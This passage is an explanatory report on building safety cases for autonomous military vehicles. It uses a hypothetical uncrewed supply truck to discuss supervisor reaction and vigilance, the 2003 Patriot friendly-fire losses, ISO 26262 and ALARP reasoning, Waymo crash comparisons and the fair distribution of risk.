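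If the supervisor responds in *t* seconds, the truck travels 5(*t* + 0.4) + 5 metres before it stops.

| Response | Time (seconds) | Distance to stop (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Driver who expects to brake | 0.7 | 10.5 |
| Surprised driver | 1.5 | 14.5 |
| Average takeover | 2.7 | 20.5 |
| Unhurried takeover while reading | 6.1 | 37.5 |

The results of these experiments do not apply exactly to the truck. Zhang and colleagues found that people respond faster in urgent situations, so Eriksson and Stanton's times are probably too long for an emergency. But takeover experiments commonly use an alarm to prompt the driver to take over. The truck cannot sound one for a person it has failed to detect, so its supervisor must first notice the problem, which takes extra time.

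Slowing the truck gives the supervisor much more time to react. At 1 m/s the truck brakes in 0.2 metres, so if it is 10 metres from a person, the supervisor has 9.4 seconds instead of 0.6. Supervision could therefore support a safety claim for a truck moving slowly through a crowded depot, provided that the supervisor is paying attention.

### Attention and over-reliance

A supervisor with nothing to do gradually loses track of what the machine is doing and why. McCloskey and colleagues call this out-of-the-loop loss of situational awareness and consider it a significant risk when a person has to take back control. Fatigue from inactivity, reduced vigilance and distraction by other tasks make it worse.

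Vigilance can decline within half an hour. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, Mackworth (1948) asked people to watch a pointer move round a dial in small steps and report occasional double steps. During a two-hour session, they missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each later half hour.

People also miss more problems when problems are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

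A supervisor can therefore become less effective as the machine becomes more reliable. Suppose the truck's supervisor behaves like the people in this experiment, and a better detector reduces dangerous scenes from 500 in every 1,000 to 10. The supervisor used to miss 35 of the 500 and now misses 3 of the 10. The truck is safer, but misses have fallen by a factor of about 12, compared with 50 for dangerous scenes. Assessors who kept using the old miss rate of 7% would predict 0.7 misses instead of 3.

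A smaller improvement in the truck could make the truck and supervisor together more dangerous. If the new detector only halved the number of dangerous scenes, and the supervisor's miss rate more than doubled because the truck seemed so dependable, there would be more collisions. A large enough improvement, such as a fifty-fold one, avoids this risk, because a supervisor who misses 7% of dangerous scenes can become at most about 14 times worse, by missing all of them.

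A supervisor who is watching closely can still fail to intervene because of over-reliance on the automation. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for 30 minutes. The car then failed to react to a stationary car or a rubbish bag in its lane. The drivers knew that the car had limitations, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of them (28%) still crashed while looking at the object. They saw the object and had working controls, but many apparently expected the car to avoid it.

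Giving one supervisor several trucks would probably make the supervisor worse at noticing failures. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, found that people were poor at noticing failures in a consistently reliable automatic system when they had other tasks, but much better when monitoring was their only task.

### Why supervisors are hard to test

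With its braking monitor, the truck has about one harmful collision every 100,000 hours. A supervisor working 2,000 hours a year would wait 50 years, on average, for a case that the monitor missed. Assessors need to know how that supervisor would respond after years without one.

Assessors cannot measure how often supervisors fail by repeating a test every minute, as they did with the monitor, because a supervisor who faces a danger every minute stays alert. Each supervisor can be surprised only once or twice. To show with 95% confidence that supervisors fail less than 10% of the time, assessors need 29 people who each pass one surprise test. Showing a failure rate below 1% takes 299 people, and showing one below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995, far more supervisors than a fleet of fifty trucks would have.

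Airport security uses a partial solution. Software adds images of fake weapons to real X-rays of luggage, which measures how many the screeners find and also makes targets less rare. The army could similarly insert artificial soldiers into the supervisor's pictures. The results would support a claim about the truck only if the artificial soldiers were as hard to see as the people the truck misses, and only while the army kept inserting them.

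### The supervisor's model of the truck

Analysts can use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to look for these problems before anyone runs an experiment. They treat the supervisor as another of the truck's controllers, who receives feedback from the screen and issues commands such as "stop" and "release the brakes".

A supervisor who is wrong about what the machine will do may give a dangerous command or withhold a necessary one. McCloskey and colleagues cite Nancy Leveson's requirement that a human controller have a model of how the automated system behaves, and they want the safety case to address the risk that this model differs from the design. For example, a supervisor may see a soldier on the screen but not intervene, believing that the truck has detected the soldier too. Developers could reduce this risk by drawing a box on the screen around everyone the detector has found, so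 that a missing box would show the supervisor that the detector had missed someone.

Assessors can check the supervisor's mental model directly. In a method developed by the engineer Mica Endsley, they stop a simulation at unpredictable moments, blank the screen and ask the supervisor what is happening and what will happen next. They could ask which people the truck has detected and whether it is about to brake, then compare the answers with the truck's log.

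The test should consist largely of scenes where the truck is about to make a mistake. Otherwise, if the detector finds 98% of people, a supervisor who always answers "the truck has seen them" will be right 98% of the time without knowing any of the detector's weaknesses. Assessors also need to repeat the test whenever the developers retrain the detector, since a supervisor who has learned that the old version misses kneeling soldiers may not know what the new one misses.

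### The Patriot losses of 2003

Patriot is an American system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Its software classifies the objects its radar detects, and the crew can authorise each launch or let the system fire automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing all three people aboard.

The Ministry of Defence published its findings on the first loss in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The Tornado was returning to Kuwait on 23 March when a battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The symbol on the battery crew's screen showed a missile heading directly for them. The crew sent the automatic radio query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer, but got no reply. They had about a minute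 to decide, and they fired.

The crew were there to catch a wrong classification, but they did not understand the situation. The other four claims about supervision more or less held. The crew saw the symbol, had a minute instead of the truck supervisor's 0.6 seconds, had working controls, and acted as the army had trained them to.

The investigators found several reasons for this. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered many types of missile from around the world. Crews had learned to recognise generic threats rather than false alarms, to react quickly, and to trust the system. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the air traffic. Most of what they knew about the Tornado therefore came from the computer whose classification they were supposed to check. The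 investigators thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

The F/A-18 was lost on 2 April. *Army of None* (Scharre, 2018) reports that a false ballistic missile track appeared while the launchers were on standby. An officer ordered the crew to bring the launchers to "ready" so that they could fire if needed. But the system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. In STPA's terms, the officer gave an unsafe command because their model of the system was wrong.

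*Patriot System Performance* (2005), a review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that operators learned to trust its software. This approach suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were nine missile attacks and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. If the software had mistaken one flight in 5,000 for a missile, about half of the missiles it reported would have been friendly aircraft. The board recommended more operator involvement and control, along with changes to software, displays and training. The other changes are essential because more control would not have helped the first crew recognise the Tornado.

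### Drivers hidden in older safety analyses

Some safety cases implicitly depend on a human supervisor. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electronic faults, grades each hazard from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development. The grade depends on how severe the harm could be, how often the driving situation arises, and how easily the driver could prevent the harm (controllability). For a potentially fatal fault in a common situation, the grade is D if fewer than 90% of drivers could prevent the harm, C if at least 90% could, and B if at least 99% could.

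These grades may no longer be valid once the driver is gone. Koopman, Kane and Black, in *The Discounted Failure Pitfall for autonomous system safety*, and other excerpts from their symposium paper, list things that analyses have expected drivers to do:

- press harder on the brake pedal when power assistance fails
- keep control after a tyre bursts
- pump the brakes by hand when the anti-lock system gives up on a slippery road
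- steer by starlight to a safe stop after the headlights fail

Suppose the truck's developers start with a civilian truck whose power-assisted brakes are graded B. If the assistance fails, a driver can push harder, but the automatic system may apply only its usual force and slow the truck at 1 m/s² instead of 2.5 m/s². The truck then needs 14.5 metres to stop from 5 m/s. If the monitor brakes 10.6 metres from someone standing still, the truck hits them at 2.8 m/s, even though the monitor worked correctly. The remote supervisor cannot help, because the stop button uses the same brakes.

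The developers need to find every such assumption, which is difficult if the truck's manufacturer will not share its analysis. In that case, Koopman, Kane and Black recommend that developers analyse the vehicle's faults again, assuming no driver, and treat defects reported in similar vehicles as faults that could happen to theirs. These defects include unintended acceleration, delayed braking and a drivetrain that reports the opposite of the vehicle's actual direction. For each fault, the developers must show either that the autonomous system can do what the driver would have done, or that the vehicle is safe without that action.

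Developers of self-driving cars often test them with a safety driver on board. A safe record from these trials, even 300,000 hours without a harmful collision, supports a claim about the vehicle and the driver together. Developers often use such a record to argue for removing the driver, but justifying that step requires evidence about the vehicle alone. To get it, assessors have to work out what would have happened without each of the driver's interventions.

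### What policy on human judgement requires

Defence policies often require human judgement over autonomous weapons. These policies do not apply to an unarmed supply truck. Developers of armed systems may be tempted to cite compliance with them as evidence that a person will prevent accidents.

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It is meant to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks. According to a Department of Defense announcement, it is also meant to preserve "appropriate levels of human judgment" when commanders and operators use force, and it requires some autonomous weapons to pass a senior review before formal development and again before fielding.

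The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. CSIS, a Washington research institute, pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the original 2012 version did not require a human in the loop. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the 2023 version kept the same basic structure and left key terms ambiguous. Yet in 2026 an official told the news outlet NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive does not make clear what level of judgement is "appropriate" or who decides. A commander might exercise that judgement by choosing where and when to activate a weapon, then have no part in its choice of targets.

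On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary with concerns about a rapid update, asking how the department would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). The deadline passed on 3 September, but no new version appears to be public, so the 2023 text seems to remain the policy in December 2026.

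The memorandum also requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary. In ISO 26262, controllability instead depends on the proportion of drivers who could prevent the harm. A truck with a camera link and a stop button might count as controllable under the memorandum even if its supervisor had only 0.6 seconds to respond.

British policy is similarly flexible. The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting limits on its operation beforehand. For real-time supervision, assessors would need evidence for the five claims about the operator. For limits set beforehand, they would need evidence that the weapon obeys them and that the commander foresaw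 the conditions.

There are good reasons to require human judgement besides preventing accidents, such as keeping someone responsible for the use of force. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) argues that people should make lethal decisions in close combat, while accepting that they can get them wrong, and that AI should help by pointing out contradictions in their information. In 2009, Ramos led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated an approaching enemy, so Ramos authorised the platoon to fire. They fired at the wrong place and two Rangers were wounded, for which Ramos took responsibility at once.

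That decision would satisfy almost any requirement for human judgement, since an experienced commander made it using several sources of information and accepted responsibility for it. To claim that such judgement prevents harm, assessors need to know how often people stop wrong attacks, how often they approve them, and how often they introduce errors the machine would not have made.

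## Arguments from comparison and acceptable risk

The truck's top claim allows almost one harmful collision per 100,000 hours. Somebody has to choose that limit, because no test, proof or service record can show that it is right. Developers may try to avoid defending a number by claiming that the truck is as safe as something people already accept, or that they have reduced the risk as far as is reasonable. Both claims still depend on decisions as well as measurements, and evidence can settle only the measurements.

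| Top claim | What assessors must measure | What somebody must decide |
|---|---|---|
| As safe as a human operator | The rate of harm for the truck and for human drivers | Which drivers, harms and conditions to compare |
| No worse than the system it replaces | The rate of harm for the truck and for the old system | Whether the old system was safe enough |
| Risk is as low as reasonably practicable | The cost of each further safety measure, and how much risk it would remove | When a cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit |
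| Acceptably safe | How often each kind of harm occurs | The limit, and who may accept the remaining risk |

### Robotaxis and human drivers

Robotaxis have now driven far enough to be compared directly with human drivers. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares its crash rates with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same cities.

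| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77% to 85%) |

The intervals are calculated from Waymo's totals of about 3, 183 and 80 crashes, compared with about 58, 1,024 and 437 expected for human drivers. They account for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but do not account for uncertainty in the human rates. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles, found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo had 96% fewer of these collisions with injuries (interval 87% to 99%).

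Independent researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, reached a similar result. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with human driving in the same areas and years. Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo also had 81% fewer injury crashes, close to the company's own figure.

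This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure people less often per mile than human drivers in the same places. Making the two rates comparable took a lot of work, and the result could have been badly wrong if the researchers had defined a crash differently for each group. Human drivers report only about half of their crashes, but until 2025 robotaxi companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage. Teoh and colleagues judged that only 22% of 736 reported robotaxi crashes were serious enough for a person to report. If they had counted every report, and Waymo's reports had included the same share of minor incidents, Waymo's crash rate would have appeared nearly 50% higher than the human rate.

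Another easy mistake is to compare a rate of crashes with a rate of crashed vehicles. In 2022, American vehicles had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but there were 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi company counts each of its own crashed vehicles, so 3.3 is the right figure to compare with its rate.

Even a sensible measure of crash severity, such as whether a vehicle was towed, can mislead, because companies often tow a robotaxi that can't continue driving itself, even if the damage is slight. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found 791 crashes after which only the automated vehicle needed towing, and 159 after which the other vehicle did. When Jang counted any crash with a tow as serious, sideswipes made up 2.2 times as large a share of serious crashes for automated vehicles as for human drivers.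 When he counted only tows of the other vehicle, the sideswipe share for automated vehicles was about a third of that for human drivers.

Robotaxis are also often empty. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the difference between automated and human-driven vehicles in the share of crashes that injure someone. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by as much as injury crashes. The uncrewed truck has no driver to injure, which is a real benefit, but a comparison that includes injured drivers could favour the truck even if it hits more pedestrians. Its developers should therefore count injuries to people outside the truck separately.

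A comparison with human drivers depends on the driving conditions as much as on the definition of harm. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in the parts of San Francisco where Waymo operates, and 1.95 in Phoenix. A fleet with a rate of 2.5 would be much safer than human drivers in San Francisco but more dangerous than those in Phoenix. Waymo adjusts the human rates for where its cars drive within each city, but not for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

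Developers also have to choose which human drivers to compare their system with. The average crash rate for human drivers includes crashes by people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Koopman and Wagner note that developers could compare only with unimpaired drivers. This would be a stricter test, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover, so nobody can calculate their crash rate directly.

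Waymo does not claim that these results show its cars are "safe enough". It makes that decision in a safety case before releasing each version of its software, whereas the crash rates combine many versions. It also says it has driven too few miles to compare deaths statistically.

### What defence usually lacks

An army rarely has as much exposure, as good a baseline or as stable a set of conditions as Waymo. Exposure is best measured by how many harmful events the old system would have caused in the same amount of driving. That number is about 1,024 for Waymo's injury comparison, but it might be one for a year of driving by the fleet of fifty trucks.

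The baseline may rest on equally little data. Suppose the army's crewed trucks had five harmful collisions in 500,000 hours on the same routes. The average is one per 100,000 hours, but the 95% interval runs from one per 43,000 to one per 310,000. A year without a harmful collision would be weak evidence that the uncrewed fleet is safer. Even if both kinds of truck were equally dangerous, there would be a 40% chance of all five collisions involving crewed trucks. The uncrewed fleet would need about 410,000 hours without a harmful collision to reduce that chance to 5%. This is more than the 300,000 hours needed to test it against a fixed limit of one per 100,000 hours, because the baseline is uncertain too.

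Many armies will not have these records. A unit may log the miles its trucks drive but not the hours they spend near people, and minor injuries may appear only in medical files. Most robotaxi companies don't publish their mileage, so IIHS could not calculate crash rates for them. Jang's method avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crash types, but it can't show whether crashes have become more or less frequent.

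Conditions in war also change faster than on city streets, and results from one theatre may not apply to another. Crewed trucks might drive in escorted convoys by day while uncrewed ones travel alone at night. The army could compare them fairly by randomly assigning supply runs to crewed or uncrewed trucks, but only where both can do the job.

A claim that a system is "no worse than the system it replaces" also depends on what it replaces. If crewed trucks travel at 40 km/h and uncrewed ones at 20 km/h, the uncrewed trucks take twice as long to deliver the same load. With equal collision rates per hour, they would injure twice as many people per tonne delivered. Koopman and Widen (2024) raise a similar concern about robotaxis in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*. Total deaths could rise even if robotaxis are as safe as human drivers, because passengers may switch to them from buses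 and trains, which are far safer than human-driven cars.

Matching the old system does not show that either system is safe, because the old one may never have been formally certified, as Lee and colleagues observe. For example, if crewed trucks injure too many soldiers, an uncrewed truck that only matches their safety record also injures too many.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law instead requires employers to reduce many risks to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, explains in *ALARP "at a glance"* that this means weighing a risk against the money, time and trouble needed to reduce it. An employer must adopt a safety measure unless these would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The test comes from a 1949 court case about whether a mine owner should have secured a road in the mine.

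Consider the proposed sensor under the truck's chassis, which would detect soldiers sheltering there. Suppose it costs £200,000 to fit and maintain on all fifty trucks for ten years. The fleet has one harmful collision a year, the sensor would prevent 5% of them, and the army values preventing one at £300,000. Over ten years, the benefit is

10 × 0.05 × £300,000 = £150,000.

The sensor costs about 1.3 times its benefit, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it, but ALARP would probably require it. HSE has no formula for "gross" disproportion. One rule of thumb, from a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, sets the limit at costs of three times the benefits for risks to workers. For the public, the limit is two times the benefits when the risk is low and ten times when it is high.

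HSE does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as the only argument. It expects employers to start with established good practice and, where a technology is too new to have any, to ask what more they could do. Employers can't refuse a measure on the grounds that they can't afford it.

ALARP does not guarantee that the remaining risk is low. If every further measure were grossly expensive, the truck could satisfy ALARP even if it injured ten soldiers a year. A safety case therefore also needs a limit on the total risk.

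### Whether ALARP needs a failure rate for software

In the sensor example, the benefit depends on how often the truck injures people. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers therefore need failure rates for software too. Ashmore, who worked at Dstl, gives the example of a system that fails if part C fails, or if parts A and B both fail. A is software, while B and C are physical parts with failure probabilities of 10⁻² and 10⁻⁵. The probability of system failure is approximately

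P(failure) ≈ P(A) × P(B) + P(C).

Engineers often give software an implausibly low failure probability, such as 10⁻³¹. The first term then becomes negligible, so they spend their money on improving C. But if the lowest figure they can justify for the software, A, is 10⁻², the first term is 10⁻⁴, ten times the second. Halving C's failure probability would then reduce the total by less than 5%, while halving B's would reduce it by about 45%. Engineers who had improved C could not credibly claim that the risk was ALARP, because they would have missed a much better use of the money. Ashmore notes that assuming an extremely high failure rate for the software causes similar problems.

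Ashmore argues that testing can often provide the missing number, because engineers can easily run millions of tests on many small embedded programs. If only a few million inputs should trigger a monitor's safety action, engineers may be able to test all of them, and sometimes they can test every possible input. For software that takes three 8-bit integers and three yes-or-no values, he estimated that a modest 32-core computer could test all of the roughly 134 million combinations within a day.

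This works well for software like the truck's braking monitor, but less well for its person detector. A program can't check millions of the detector's answers without a separate record of where the people are. Ashmore accepts that quantification won't be practical for every piece of software, and therefore considers standards unlikely to require it.

Part of his argument still applies when the exact failure rate is unknown, because engineers may need only a rough estimate. In his example, the two terms are equal when A's failure probability is 10⁻³. Engineers who can show that the probability is well above or below that value know where to spend money first.

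When they can't show even this, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. Here it is the army, which may refuse the chassis sensor only if it shows that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. With a disproportion factor of three and the sensor's other figures unchanged, the army must show that the truck has fewer than one harmful collision per 225,000 hours. By the zero-failure rule, that takes 675,000 hours without a harmful collision, or nearly seven years for the fleet. Until then, the army should fit the sensor. An unknown failure rate can therefore be a reason to adopt a safety measure, but not to claim that no further measures are needed.

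### The top claim in an American framework

Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, propose a single top claim for all AI systems in the US Department of Defense, where several of them work. The claim is that a system used within its defined scope will achieve its intended outcomes and create no unacceptable risks throughout its life. Most of the claim's terms combine facts with judgements.

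| Term | Factual part | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Defined scope | Whether the truck is on an approved route and below its speed limit | Which routes and speeds to approve |
| Intended outcomes | What share of loads arrives on time | What share is enough |
| Risks | How likely each kind of harm is, and how severe | How to weigh a rare death against frequent minor injuries |
| Unacceptable | Whether the measured risk exceeds a stated limit | What the limit should be |
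| Throughout its life | Whether the truck still meets its limits after each change | Which changes require a new assessment |

The framework deliberately sets no limits on risk or performance. Developers must establish how the relevant stakeholders will judge risk and performance, and a system counts as "assured" once those stakeholders have enough confidence in the top claim and accept the case for it. "Assured" therefore describes stakeholders' opinions as well as the system. Two commanders could agree on every measurement but disagree about whether the truck's risks are acceptable, and both could accept a truck that later proves dangerous.

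The definition of harm also includes damage to the mission. This makes sense for a general framework, but it allows developers to trade injuries against late deliveries within a single judgement about risk. For the truck, separate claims about injuries and deliveries would be clearer. The safety case could state that the truck has fewer than one harmful collision per 100,000 hours, with 95% confidence, and then record who accepted that limit and why. This would separate the claim, which new evidence could refute, from the decision to accept the limit, which a new commander could reconsider.

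### Safety and the lawful use of force

Safety engineers in the American military use "mishap" for an event that causes unintentional death, injury or damage. Because weapons are meant to cause harm, a safety case for an armed system has to distinguish unintended harm from the harm its users intend.

Suppose the army mounts a remotely operated gun on the truck. Engineers can support claims about its safety by measuring how often it fires without a command and how far its shots land from the aiming point. But if the operator aims at a surrendering soldier, a gun that works as designed will hit the soldier, and the attack will be unlawful.

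The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and forbids attacks that they expect to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage. Whether an attack meets these rules depends on the target, the surroundings and what the attackers knew at the time, so a low average failure rate doesn't show whether a particular attack is lawful. Conversely, lawyers' approval of a gun for use against enemy vehicles, even if correct, is not evidence that the gun won't fire accidentally in storage.

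Some evidence bears on both questions. If the gun's software mistakes civilians for soldiers in 2% of cases, engineers need that figure to estimate unintended harm, and commanders need it to decide whether they may lawfully rely on the software. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 intended to fire but did not intend to hit a friendly aircraft. A safety analysis has to include such cases as well as accidental launches.

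Kapusta and colleagues want to combine safety, legal and other reviews in one assurance case, because separate offices may miss problems that involve more than one of them. A single case could help, as long as the claims about safety and lawfulness each have their own evidence.

### When the average hides a group

The overall injury rate can fall while the risk to some people rises. Suppose the truck's route passes through a village, and its developers trained the detector mostly on pictures of soldiers. The table compares ten years of injuries from crewed and uncrewed trucks.

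| People injured in ten years | Crewed trucks | Uncrewed trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 6 | 0 |
| Soldiers on foot | 3 | 3 |
| Villagers | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 6 |

An autonomous system could reduce total injuries by 40% but triple the number of villagers hurt. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) reports that the philosopher Patrick Lin has raised this problem as an objection to self-driving cars. If fewer people die in cars but more cyclists die, society might reject the change even though total deaths have fallen.

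A system that tries to minimise total risk can also shift risk from some people to others. In an example from *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020), an automated car moves away from a large lorry and closer to a small car, because hitting the small car would do less damage overall. The paper draws on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's questions about such decisions, including whether the people exposed to a risk benefit from it and whether they had any say. The villagers receive none of the truck's supplies and were not consulted.

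ALARP doesn't fully prevent this. HSE expects an employer to consider each exposed population, but if a safety measure moves a risk from one group to another and the hazard stays the same, the employer may subtract the added risk from the benefit. A large enough benefit to drivers could therefore outweigh the harm to villagers. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) instead makes the fair distribution of risks and benefits a separate claim that developers must support with its own argument.

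Developers can check for such shifts when they have enough exposure. Waymo's vehicles had 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 86% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists than human drivers. The truck's developers could not rely on injury counts this way. Even if villagers were no more at risk than before, and both fleets drove the same hours, there would be a 31% chance that the uncrewed trucks had injured at least three of the four injured villagers. The developers would learn more by measuring how often the detector misses villagers, including children, in staged encounters with dummies. They could then set a limit for each group as well as for the total.
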